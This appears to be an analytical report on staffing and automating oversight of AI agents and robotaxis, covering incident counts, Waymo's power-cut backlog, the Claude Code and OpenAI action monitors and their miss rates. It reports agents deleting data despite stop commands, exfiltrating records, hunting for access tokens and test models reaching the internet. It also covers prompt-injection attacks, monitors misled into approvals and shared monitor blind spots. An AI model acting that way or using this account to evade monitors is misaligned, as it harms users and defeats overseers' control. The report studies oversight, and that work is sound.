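Usage data show what people approve, but not what happens when an agent goes wrong. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 incidents from two public repositories, which summarise cases of harm or controversy and link to press reports. They searched 3,754 records for 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". Removing duplicates left 950 candidates, of which they rejected 255, for instance because the system was not an agent or had caused no harm.

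The researchers checked 280 of the records that the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the same two repositories would contain about 230 more incidents.

The researchers defined 12 types of failure, three of which concern noticing a problem or stopping it. They gave each of the 695 incidents every label that fitted, for a total of 1,142 labels. They also defined agents broadly. In 453 incidents, many of them involving chatbots, the user took part at every step. Only the other 242 had what the researchers call high autonomy, meaning that the system made decisions and acted on them itself.

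| Type of failure | All 695 incidents | The 242 with high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 38 (16%) |
| The failure was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it in time | 60 | 54 (22%) |
| Someone tried to stop the system or hand over to a person, and failed | 42 | 17 (7%) |

The deletion at PocketOS is one of the 60 cases without a timely intervention. In another, someone used a routine-looking request to trick a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records. The agent did not need approval, and the log recorded the export only after the data had left. More reviewers would not have helped in either case unless the software had also made the agent wait for approval.

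In some of the 42 failed interventions, a person noticed the problem quickly. An AI alignment director at Meta watched an agent built on OpenClaw begin to delete her email. The agent did not stop when she sent commands from her phone, and it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and ended the process. At an Australian telecommunications company, a bot kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it. In these cases, a working stop control would have helped more than additional staff.

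Extra reviewers could help most with the errors that nobody noticed. An agent from Lovable, a company whose software builds applications, wrote an access check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and let unauthorized ones in. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw. A reviewer with time to test the check could have found it before release.

Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe the public record, not how often each failure happens, so the difference between 54 and 38 does not show that agents more often act too fast for people than escape their notice. A database lost in nine seconds is more likely to make the news than an error found months later, and an error that nobody finds cannot enter a repository.

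The repositories do not record how many actions an agent took between the last human input and the harm, whether there was an approval gate, or whether anyone could have undone the result. Wang and colleagues did not code the number of reviewers or how long they took to notice the problem. Problems that reviewers catch inside a company rarely become public, so the collection includes problems they missed but few of those they caught, and, as with accident reports, it cannot be used to calculate a miss rate.

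Complete logs can supply some of the missing times. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together on test tasks. Errors typically occurred 18 per cent of the way through a run, and another 67 per cent of the run typically passed before the agents gave a wrong final answer or the run ended. In an hour-long run, the error would occur after about 11 minutes and the failure would become plain about 40 minutes later.

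In 72 per cent of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. A person reading the log during the run might have acted, but one who waited for an obviously wrong result would have used up most of the hour. No human reviewers took part, however, and people might have overlooked the evidence too.

### Remote assistants for driverless taxis

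Driverless taxis are a rare case in which the number of human reviewers is public. Waymo runs them in six US cities. When one of its cars meets an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a remote assistant, whose advice the car's software may accept or reject. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), who was investigating the industry, Waymo said that assistants wait in a shared pool, answer a request and return to the pool, rather than watching the cars continuously.

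Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The fleet provides more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 rides an hour for each assistant. Neither ratio measures the true workload, because some cars are parked or charging, and some of the 70 assistants belong to a specialist team that deals with collisions and the emergency services, which leaves fewer people for ordinary questions.

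One person cannot watch 43 cars at once but can answer their requests for help if the requests are short and do not all arrive together. The arrangement also depends on each car detecting that it needs help, because an assistant who sees only the cases a car refers cannot catch a mistake the car does not detect.

According to Waymo's letter, the average time from a request to an answer is "a matter of seconds", including the assistant's review time. The company also publishes one-way network delays of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. These figures exclude the wait for a free assistant and the time the assistant takes to decide.

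A remote assistant's quick answer can still be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites an NTSB investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Waymo had told the senator that its cars can reject bad advice.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to California's regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

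The first traffic lights failed at about noon, and the cars ran without notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m. requests from the cars rose far above their usual level. Answers took longer, and some cars waited at junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. Its response time was therefore about 55 minutes measured from the surge in requests, or nearly six hours measured from the first traffic light failures.

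Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96 per cent of them ended with the car driving on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* describes this as "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", but there were only 829 cars, which stopped about twice each on average. Waymo says ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. In at least 63 instances, someone had to retrieve a car.

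According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one took 53 minutes. A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5.14 p.m. Staff first called the hotline at 5.28, and at 5.55 they were still asking when help would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

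The city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. After an operator orders a fleet to stop, somebody still has to clear each stranded car from the road. An incident log that ended at 5:55 p.m. would leave out much of the disruption.

### Staffing, demand or design

The immediate cause of the backlog was a surge in requests, which Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes as a "concentrated spike". But power cuts are foreseeable, and Waymo's own rules caused this one to trigger so many requests. The company had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment, when it had fewer cars, and had not yet adapted them to its current scale. The system could not use the answer given to one car to inform the others that the whole district had lost power.

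A rough calculation also suggests that the total number of assistants was not the main problem. Waymo's cars crossed just over 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every crossing had needed a ten-second answer, and all the requests had come within one hour, about 20 assistants could have answered them. Waymo had about 70 on duty two months later. Either the answers took far longer than usual, or the cars sent many other requests as traffic jammed, or few assistants were free. Waymo passes each request only to someone certified for that type of task, so far fewer than 70 may be able to answer a particular question.

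Requiring cars to stay put until someone answered made matters worse. This approach, called default-deny, is usually safer for software, but a car stopped at a junction is itself a hazard. Stanford CIS, a centre for research on technology law, notes in an analysis that some robotaxis were blocking others. It argues that such a jam may be difficult to clear if the company treats each car as independent, since staff may have to free certain cars first.

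Staffing seems more to blame for the delays on the hotline. The city's calls occupied an average of about half a telephone line over the five hours, including time on hold. A few operators reserved for emergency services could probably have answered them promptly, unless many other callers were using the same line. Waymo also had a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline during an incident without getting an effective response.

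Most of Waymo's published remedies are design changes. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests, and staff get an automatic alert when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly rise. Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training and begun to rank problems by urgency. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives would not say when the company would increase its capacity to respond.

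These measures should help in the next power cut but may do little in a different kind of emergency. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Spare assistants are useful in any surge, including one the designers did not foresee.

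Waymo's competitor Zoox described a more general safeguard in its reply to Senator Markey. The company monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, offers fewer taxis, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. This is similar to the load limit that Reid and colleagues propose for AI agents. Zoox gave no figures for the workload that triggers these steps, and its letter does not show how the system performs when taxis across a whole city need help at once.

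### Tests that reached real systems

Unlike Waymo's cars, which requested help, AI models under test in 2026 entered real organisations' computer systems without anyone stopping them. The company responsible learned of it from old records.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three such incidents, which it attributes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) to a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner. According to its September account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was online. People have little reason to watch for outside access during a test if they believe it is impossible.

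Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have gained internet access. According to McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Anthropic began this review after OpenAI disclosed that one of its own test agents had escaped. Each incident therefore went undetected from some point during the test until the review. If the tests had finished long before the review began, a faster review would have shortened this delay only slightly.

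Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. A reviewer who read 100 runs every working day would come across an incident once in nearly two years on average, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that the reviewer might well miss it. Reading all the runs at five minutes each would take one person about 11,750 hours, or roughly seven years. Adding a few reviewers would help little, but checking whether the test environment was connected to the internet could have prevented the problem before the first run.

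Investigating an incident takes even longer than responding to it. Anthropic has commissioned METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to run an independent investigation for an initial eight weeks. Response latency doesn't include this later work, but the same people may have to both respond to incidents and investigate them.

### Halting a job in 35 seconds

OpenAI said in its November 2026 statement *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This figure is unusually precise, but it covers only the last stage of a response, after someone or something has noticed the problem and decided to act.

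OpenAI's other reported targets show how much longer the earlier stages may take. Software inspects the models' activity and passes possible problems to automated investigators. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, staff then have 30 minutes to confirm that the alert is false, or the process is halted.

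If these are separate stages, a job could run for just over an hour after the software raised a concern while OpenAI still met every target, and the 35 seconds would be about 1 per cent of that time. If both outlets are describing the same half-hour, the share is about 2 per cent. Either way, the time is counted only from when the software raises a concern, so a problem it misses could continue indefinitely. An agent like the one at PocketOS would have finished its deletion before a halt order took effect, even if the order had been given immediately.

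The system stops by default when no one answers an alert, so a shortage of reviewers should lead to needless halts and complaints rather than missed problems. Managers may then be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, which would hide the shortage again.

### Figures that operators keep back

Anyone judging the effect of a staffing cut would want to know how many reviewers were on shift, how many agents each oversaw, and how long problems lasted before someone noticed. Operators seldom publish any of these figures. Waymo discloses how many assistants are on duty and the size of its fleet, but told Senator Markey that its actual ratios of assistants to vehicles were confidential. When asked how many remote operators it had at each site, Tesla named the two cities but gave no numbers.

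All seven driverless vehicle companies that the senator questioned refused to say how often their remote staff intervene. Without that rate, we can't tell whether a team with 43 cars per assistant is mostly idle or close to its limit. Waymo argues that the number of requests alone means little, because its cars resolve the vast majority before an assistant answers. That is a reason to publish both the number of requests and the share that needed an answer.

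The data on coding agents has a similar gap. Anthropic's August figures include how often Claude Code users approve a prompt, but not how long they look at it or how many agents each person is running.

Averages also conceal the occasions when staffing matters most. If remote assistants answer 10,000 requests in ten seconds each, and a power cut then makes 200 more wait ten minutes, the average wait is about 22 seconds, which an operator could truthfully call a matter of seconds. Reporting the slowest 1 per cent of answers, with the number of staff on duty at the time, would reveal the ten-minute waits. San Francisco has asked the state regulator to make the number, duration and location of long stops public, but Waymo regards its routine reports of them as confidential.

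## Tests of automated monitors as a substitute for human reviewers

A company that cuts review staff can use an automated monitor in three ways. The monitor can replace a reviewer and decide by itself which actions to allow, choose which cases a reviewer sees, or alert a reviewer who is already watching.

| Role of the monitor | Response latency | Misses | Load on reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the reviewer | Very short, with no queue | Nobody else sees what the monitor lets through | Falls almost to zero |
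| Choosing what the reviewer sees | Shorter for flagged cases, which no longer wait behind harmless ones | Reviewers can catch only flagged problems | Falls by an amount that depends on false alarms |
| Alerting a reviewer who is watching | Shorter if the reviewer responds | The reviewer can still catch what the monitor misses | Stays the same or rises |

Automated monitors that only issue alerts save little staff time, because somebody still has to watch, as air traffic controllers do in towers with conflict alerts. The saving can be nearly total when the monitor chooses which cases people review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, of which people read about 50. Doubling the number of reviewers would still leave 99.9 per cent of the flagged transcripts unread, so what reviewers catch depends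 almost entirely on how the software picks the 50.

Reviewers find more errors when a monitor selects well what they check. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system that extracts results from clinical trials and sends a person the table entries on which two AI agents disagree. These made up 15.6 per cent of the entries but contained 40 per cent of the errors. Checking them raised accuracy from 91.7 to 95.2 per cent, while checking the same number of entries at random raised it to only 93.0 per cent. But most of the errors were in entries the system did not send for review. About a third of all errors were in entries that both agents had left blank, and a reviewer who checked those too had to read 63 per cent of the table.

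### How Claude Code's monitor works

Auto mode in Claude Code replaces the human reviewer for most actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. The first tier runs without a check and covers actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, and actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. The second tier, edits to files inside the project, also runs unchecked because version control keeps the earlier versions. All other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the monitor, a language model that decides whether each one can run.

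The monitor first gives a one-word verdict on each action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the same model reconsiders the action, reasoning step by step, and can release it. Most actions pass the first check, so the slower reasoning is seldom needed.

Anthropic gives the monitor the user's messages and the agent's commands, but removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve a command. It also removes the results of earlier commands, since a web page or file may contain hidden instructions from an attacker. Without those results, the monitor cannot check where some details came from. If an agent cancels a job the user never named, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

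More than 20 default rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company and weakening security. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, an agent hit a login error and began searching for other access tokens. The PocketOS deletion, which involved a different company's tool, began in much the same way.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user. If the agent is running without a user interface, the session ends instead.

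Having an automated monitor check each command before it runs largely removes the problem of the reversibility window. The monitor can block a deletion that would finish in nine seconds, and it has no backlog at busy times. Its weakness is that the harmful actions it wrongly allows run as promptly as the safe ones.

### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 simulated attempts to leak data.

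| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Simulated leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms, but it also released dangerous actions that the first had stopped, and these account for more than half of the 17 per cent. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. It could also be higher for dangerous actions in general, because the 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, which excludes actions that nobody noticed.

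In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user might ask an agent to tidy up some proposed code changes, and the agent might overwrite the shared version history. Anthropic says it has not found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The user could settle many of these cases by answering one question, since only the user knows what the request meant. This supports keeping a person available even when the software is better at spotting danger.

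Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests that were deliberately ambiguous about what the user had authorised. OwnYourAI's summary of their work, also titled *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gives a miss rate of 81 per cent over 253 actions that changed something, largely because file edits bypassed the monitor. The researchers chose hard cases, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. The result does show a risk of letting edits through unchecked, because version control can undo a bad edit only after someone has noticed it, and a company that has cut its reviewers may have nobody reading the edits.

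### Serious harm in flagged sessions

In a comparison from May and June 2026, Anthropic took real sessions that its safety software had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, and had a model grade each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. The model found severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

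These are shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode produced 24 severely harmful sessions in every 100,000, but the software flagged 1,000 of the auto mode sessions and only 381 of the manual ones. The rates would then be 2.4 and 6.3 per cent. Anthropic has not published how many sessions it graded or what made the software flag them, so outsiders cannot rule out this explanation.

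Users also chose their own mode, and early adopters of auto mode may have been more skilled or used it for safer work. But auto mode lets agents work for longer, which gives each session more chances to go wrong, so the comparison could also understate the monitor's performance.

The grading model may also miss the same kinds of harm as the monitor. If so, it will miss a larger share of the harm in auto mode sessions, where the monitor has already stopped the kinds that both detect. People could check this by grading a random sample of sessions from each mode without knowing which was which. The result agrees with Anthropic's experiment on 1,053 testers but is weaker evidence, because the sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode.

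### Attacks on the monitors

A company can fix an automated monitor for all its users at once, but it cannot fix fatigue in human reviewers this way. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted simulated attacks into records of coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic then gave the monitor more information, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

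Another favourable result is weaker evidence for the monitor than it seems, because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks and left the monitor almost nothing to catch. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. Even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average, or less than one in 720.

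In the same tests, attacks succeeded 19 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.8 per cent of the time with OpenAI's monitor, Auto-review, a fall of about 70 per cent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that 9,280 of 10,000 actions in a typical sample stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do limited damage. The monitor reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and asked the user in three.

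The monitor reduced the number of requests a developer faced from 720 to three. In tests on simulated cases, it refused 90.3 per cent of overreaching actions. Anthropic's monitor blocked 89 per cent in the tester study, though on a different set of actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled the monitor into approving commands, and that an agent hiding its aims could do harm inside the sandbox, where the monitor does not check actions.

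### What 100,000 actions would leave for reviewers

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, and a monitor sends every action it flags to a reviewer. If the monitor misses 11 per cent of the dangerous actions, as Anthropic's did in the tester study, it flags 89 of them. If it also flags 0.4 per cent of the 99,900 harmless actions, the reviewer receives about 400 more. The table also gives the results for both versions of the monitor in the March tests, and the review time at 40 seconds per decision.

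| Set-up | Actions reviewed | Dangerous actions among them | Dangerous actions nobody reviews | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100,000 | 100 | 0 | 1,111 hours |
| 11% misses, 0.4% false alarms | 489 | 89 | 11 | 5.4 hours |
| 17% misses, 0.4% false alarms | 483 | 83 | 17 | 5.4 hours |
| First stage alone: 6.6% misses, 8.5% false alarms | 8,585 | 93 | 7 | 95 hours |

Either version of the full monitor cuts review time by more than 99 per cent. The rarity effect should also shrink, because about one in six queued actions is dangerous, rather than one in a thousand.

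The company would hardly notice the increase from 11 to 17 per cent. A manager would see a queue that is six items shorter and takes the same time to clear, while the number of dangerous actions that nobody reviews would rise by more than half.

Reviewers who check only flagged actions cannot catch the 11 dangerous actions that the monitor missed. They can usefully release the 400 harmless actions it flagged, but each dangerous action they approve by mistake is another miss. If they approved dangerous actions at the testers' rate of 86 per cent, 77 of the 89 flagged would get through, bringing the total to 88. The company would have been much safer letting the monitor block every action it flagged. Real reviewers should do better with a short queue of actions that already carry a warning, but human review is worth adding only if they do.

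To find the other 11, reviewers have to look at actions the monitor passed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged cases. With random sampling, a reviewer would have to read about 9,000 unflagged actions, or 100 hours' worth, to find one dangerous action on average. Planting known dangerous actions would give a quicker estimate of the miss rate.

As the last row shows, using only the cautious first stage would send reviewers ten additional dangerous actions and add about 90 hours of work, or nine hours for each of those actions. A company with enough staff could therefore use a more sensitive monitor, while one that cuts staff is likely to want a less sensitive one.

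However, more staff would help only if they stayed attentive, because dangerous actions would again be rare, at about 1 per cent of the longer queue. If reviewers missed 30 per cent of them, as Wolfe's searchers did at that frequency, there would be 35 misses in total. The shorter queue in the March tests would do equally badly only if reviewers missed more than a fifth of its dangerous actions.

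### AI supervisors that watch a running agent

The monitors in these tests approve or block single actions. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether a model that follows an agent through a long task can prevent a failure. It used 62 failed and 25 successful recorded runs of agents doing office work for a simulated online shop, such as calculating refunds or applying a product recall.

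Each supervising model followed a run step by step, without access to its outcome. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, it could let the agent proceed or substitute a different action, but it could intervene only once per run. The researchers then restored the simulation to the moment of the intervention and let the original agent finish the task five times with the new action and five times with the old one. The difference in success rates is the effect of the intervention. The net score averages this effect over all 87 runs and subtracts five points for each intervention, as a penalty for interrupting the agent.

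| Supervisor | Net damage prevented | Gain in success on failing runs | Failing runs with an intervention | False alarms in 25 good runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 points | 45.5 points | 59 of 62 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 43.5 | 62 of 62 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 35.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 32.9 | 62 of 62 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 30.6 | 62 of 62 | 3 |

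All five models intervened in nearly every failing run and left most of the successful ones alone, so they could usually tell the two apart. They were much less successful at preventing the failures. A staffing plan that relies on software to detect failures may still need people who know how to respond to them.

The ranking also depended on when the model judged the run. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at repairing a failed run, with a gain of 45.2 points, when it had the whole record and knew that the run had failed. It did worst at live supervision, 14.5 points lower on the same runs. The other three models that did both jobs showed no clear difference between them. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document, after which the agent could repeat its mistake. A company that picks a monitor for how well it explains old incidents could therefore end up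 with one that is poor at live supervision.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model whose weights anyone can download, was statistically tied with the leader, which makes a check before every irreversible action look affordable. But the two best supervisors also wrote the most, about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens (word fragments) per check, compared with 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, each check would take them about 60 to 90 seconds. An agent waiting at a gate can tolerate this delay more easily than one fighting an intruder.

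The share of false alarms looks low partly because most of the runs were going to fail. If only 100 of 10,000 runs were going to fail, a supervisor with Gemini's rates would intervene in about 95 of those and in nearly 800 good ones. False alarms did almost no harm in the simulation because the agent usually completed the task anyway, but each would take time if a person had to judge it. Twenty-five good runs are also too few to measure the rate precisely, and two-thirds of the failures came from a single model. Canale and Soulis tested no human supervisors, so they could compare the monitors only with one another.

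### Mammograms with fewer readings

Medicine has tested automation on a much larger scale and measured real outcomes. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either that procedure or one in which software sorted the images by risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked on the screen.

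Radiologists found 80.5 per cent of the cancers with the software and 73.8 per cent without it. In both groups, they correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. An interim analysis had found a 44 per cent cut in reading workload. Most of that cut follows from the procedure. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90 per cent of the images went to one reader instead of two, which alone would reduce the number of readings by 45 per cent.

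The gain in detection is less certain than the two percentages make it look. Each is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the ones diagnosed in the following two years. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that screening found 338 cancers with the software and 262 without it, while 82 and 93 were diagnosed later. Most of the improvement in the percentage therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might have stayed unnoticed for years. The fall in later cancers is closer to a fall in misses, but it could be due to chance. Still, the trial gives good evidence that using fewer readings did not make screening much worse.

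At least one radiologist read every image in the trial, and software selected the images for which a second reader would be most useful. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to reduce review work, but a company that copied the design would still have a person review every consequential action and would use its monitor to assign a second reviewer to the riskiest. Most companies that deploy agents are trying to avoid having a person review every such action.

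Reading scans for cancer is also easier to automate than live oversight. The image does not change while the radiologist looks at it, a delay of a day rarely matters, and no one is trying to deceive the software. Follow-up reveals many of the missed cancers within two years, so the hospital can measure its mistakes, while a company may never learn that an agent leaked a file. Gommers and colleagues tested one system in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

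### Alerts on hospital wards

Hospital wards are closer to live monitoring, because patients get worse while staff are busy elsewhere. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 American hospital units to use an automated alert system or to carry on as usual. The system estimated each patient's risk every hour and showed it to the whole team as a green, yellow or red icon.

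Across 60,893 hospital stays, the hazard of death was 35.6 per cent lower in units with the system. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55 per cent with the system and 0.95 per cent without it, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9 per cent more likely with the system, possibly because staff were acting sooner.

If the alerts caused more transfers to intensive care, they would also have removed some deaths from the count without saving anyone. The trial counted a death only if it was the first serious event of the stay, so it left out patients who died after being transferred. This is unlikely to explain the whole result. After adjusting for group size, the units with alerts had about 58 more transfers and 133 fewer deaths than expected, so deaths would have fallen substantially even if every extra transferred patient had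 died.

This is not a reason to employ fewer nurses, because the software estimates risk from how often nurses check a patient and what they write. Nurses make extra checks when something worries them. Rossetti says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system "would not work without" nurses' decisions. If a ward lost nurses and the rest had no time for extra checks, the software might underestimate patients' risk because their records had fewer entries. Rossetti and colleagues point out that the system worked during a period of widespread short staffing, but they did not compare well-staffed units with badly staffed ones.

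Staff must also be available to answer alerts. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a non-randomised trial of software that predicts cardiac arrest, reports that staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours after only 48 per cent of 2,906 alerts. Those patients had about half as many arrests as the others. Staff may have responded to the patients they could help most, so the alerts may explain only part of the difference. A smaller team would probably leave even more alerts unanswered.

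Few trials have measured how much time alerts save. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes two randomised trials of alerts for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In one, where the software also notified a pharmacist, the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In the other, at a Thai hospital that was already fast, it fell from 50 to 46 minutes. These reductions are useful in hospital, but they do not show that alerts would help people react quickly enough to stop an AI agent within seconds.

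The results for CONCERN are also better than is usual for early warning scores. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* describes the evidence that such scores reduce deaths as mixed. For the score used on the English wards, *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* found that the apparent benefit came from uncontrolled before-and-after studies, and the one randomised trial found no improvement.

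### Shared blind spots

Replacing ten reviewers with one model removes the variety in their weaknesses. If the monitor misclassifies a kind of action, it will probably do so in every session where that action appears. If the agent is a similar model, it may make the same mistake.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes a weakness common to many models. Nine models acted as monitors in a test where they had to spot a value of the wrong kind for its field. A 20-line program could do the task perfectly, but the models were right only 61 per cent of the time on average, and guessing would have scored 50. More capable models did no better, although nine are too few to rule out a modest difference. Adding one sentence that told the monitor what to compare raised scores to almost 100 per cent. The weakness was easy to fix once someone had found it, which is a reason to keep people looking for such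 faults.

Adding more monitors helps less than simple multiplication implies. If two monitors each miss 11 per cent of dangerous actions and their errors are unrelated, both will miss 0.11², or 1.2 per cent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.25 between models' errors when they judged the same claims. With that correlation, both monitors would miss

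0.11² + 0.25 × 0.11 × 0.89 = 0.037

or 3.7 per cent. Four of the 100 dangerous actions would get past both, instead of one. The second monitor is still well worth having on these figures. The study also found that combining models from different families lowered the correlation but did not remove the blind spot.

Monitors can also fail together when they judge from the same evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to pay an invoice while three models judge the payment from the same email, and calls them "one monitor counted three times". If the email is a convincing forgery, all three may approve. Checking the bank details against the supplier's earlier invoices would do more to catch the forgery than having a fourth model read the email.

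The testers caught hardly any of the dangerous commands that the monitor allowed, so human reviewers won't necessarily catch what a monitor misses. Reviewers help most when they have information that the monitor lacks, such as which volume holds the live database.

A model can be useful for checking work produced by the same model, despite their shared weaknesses. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came second among the supervisors in the online shop, even though the same model had produced 41 of the 62 failures. Having a separate role and time to reason was evidently enough for it to catch many of them.

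### Hard cases and tired reviewers

Automation leaves people with the rare and difficult cases but can take away the routine practice they need to handle them, as *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) warns. For example, Claude Code returns control to the user after three of the agent's actions in a row are blocked. By then, the agent has already tried several unsafe routes, and the user may not have looked at the session for an hour.

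The low workload also makes it hard to justify a team. Reviewing the 489 escalations in the example takes 5.4 hours, less than one person's working day. But if the agents produce escalations around the clock, someone must always be available, and covering a single post day and night takes at least four or five people, who would be idle most of the time. A company that staffs only for the workload will have one reviewer and no coverage while that person is asleep.

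Reviewers could spend some of their idle time practising. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends budgeting to train the people who must handle rare failures, and Reid and colleagues note that planted failures can keep reviewers engaged and maintain their skills. Reviewers can also use spare time to handle a surge in flagged findings. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) warns that such a surge can hide the failures that need immediate action, and proposes sorting the findings by severity, probability and exposure before anyone reads them.

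The best reply to all these objections is that they compare the monitor with a careful human reviewer, and such reviewers are rare. Anthropic makes this argument about its monitor, which has a 17 per cent miss rate. It considers this a large improvement for people who have switched off permission prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who checks every action carefully. The testers in its experiment were much closer to the first group. Meta argues similarly by comparing its systems' errors with those of its moderators.

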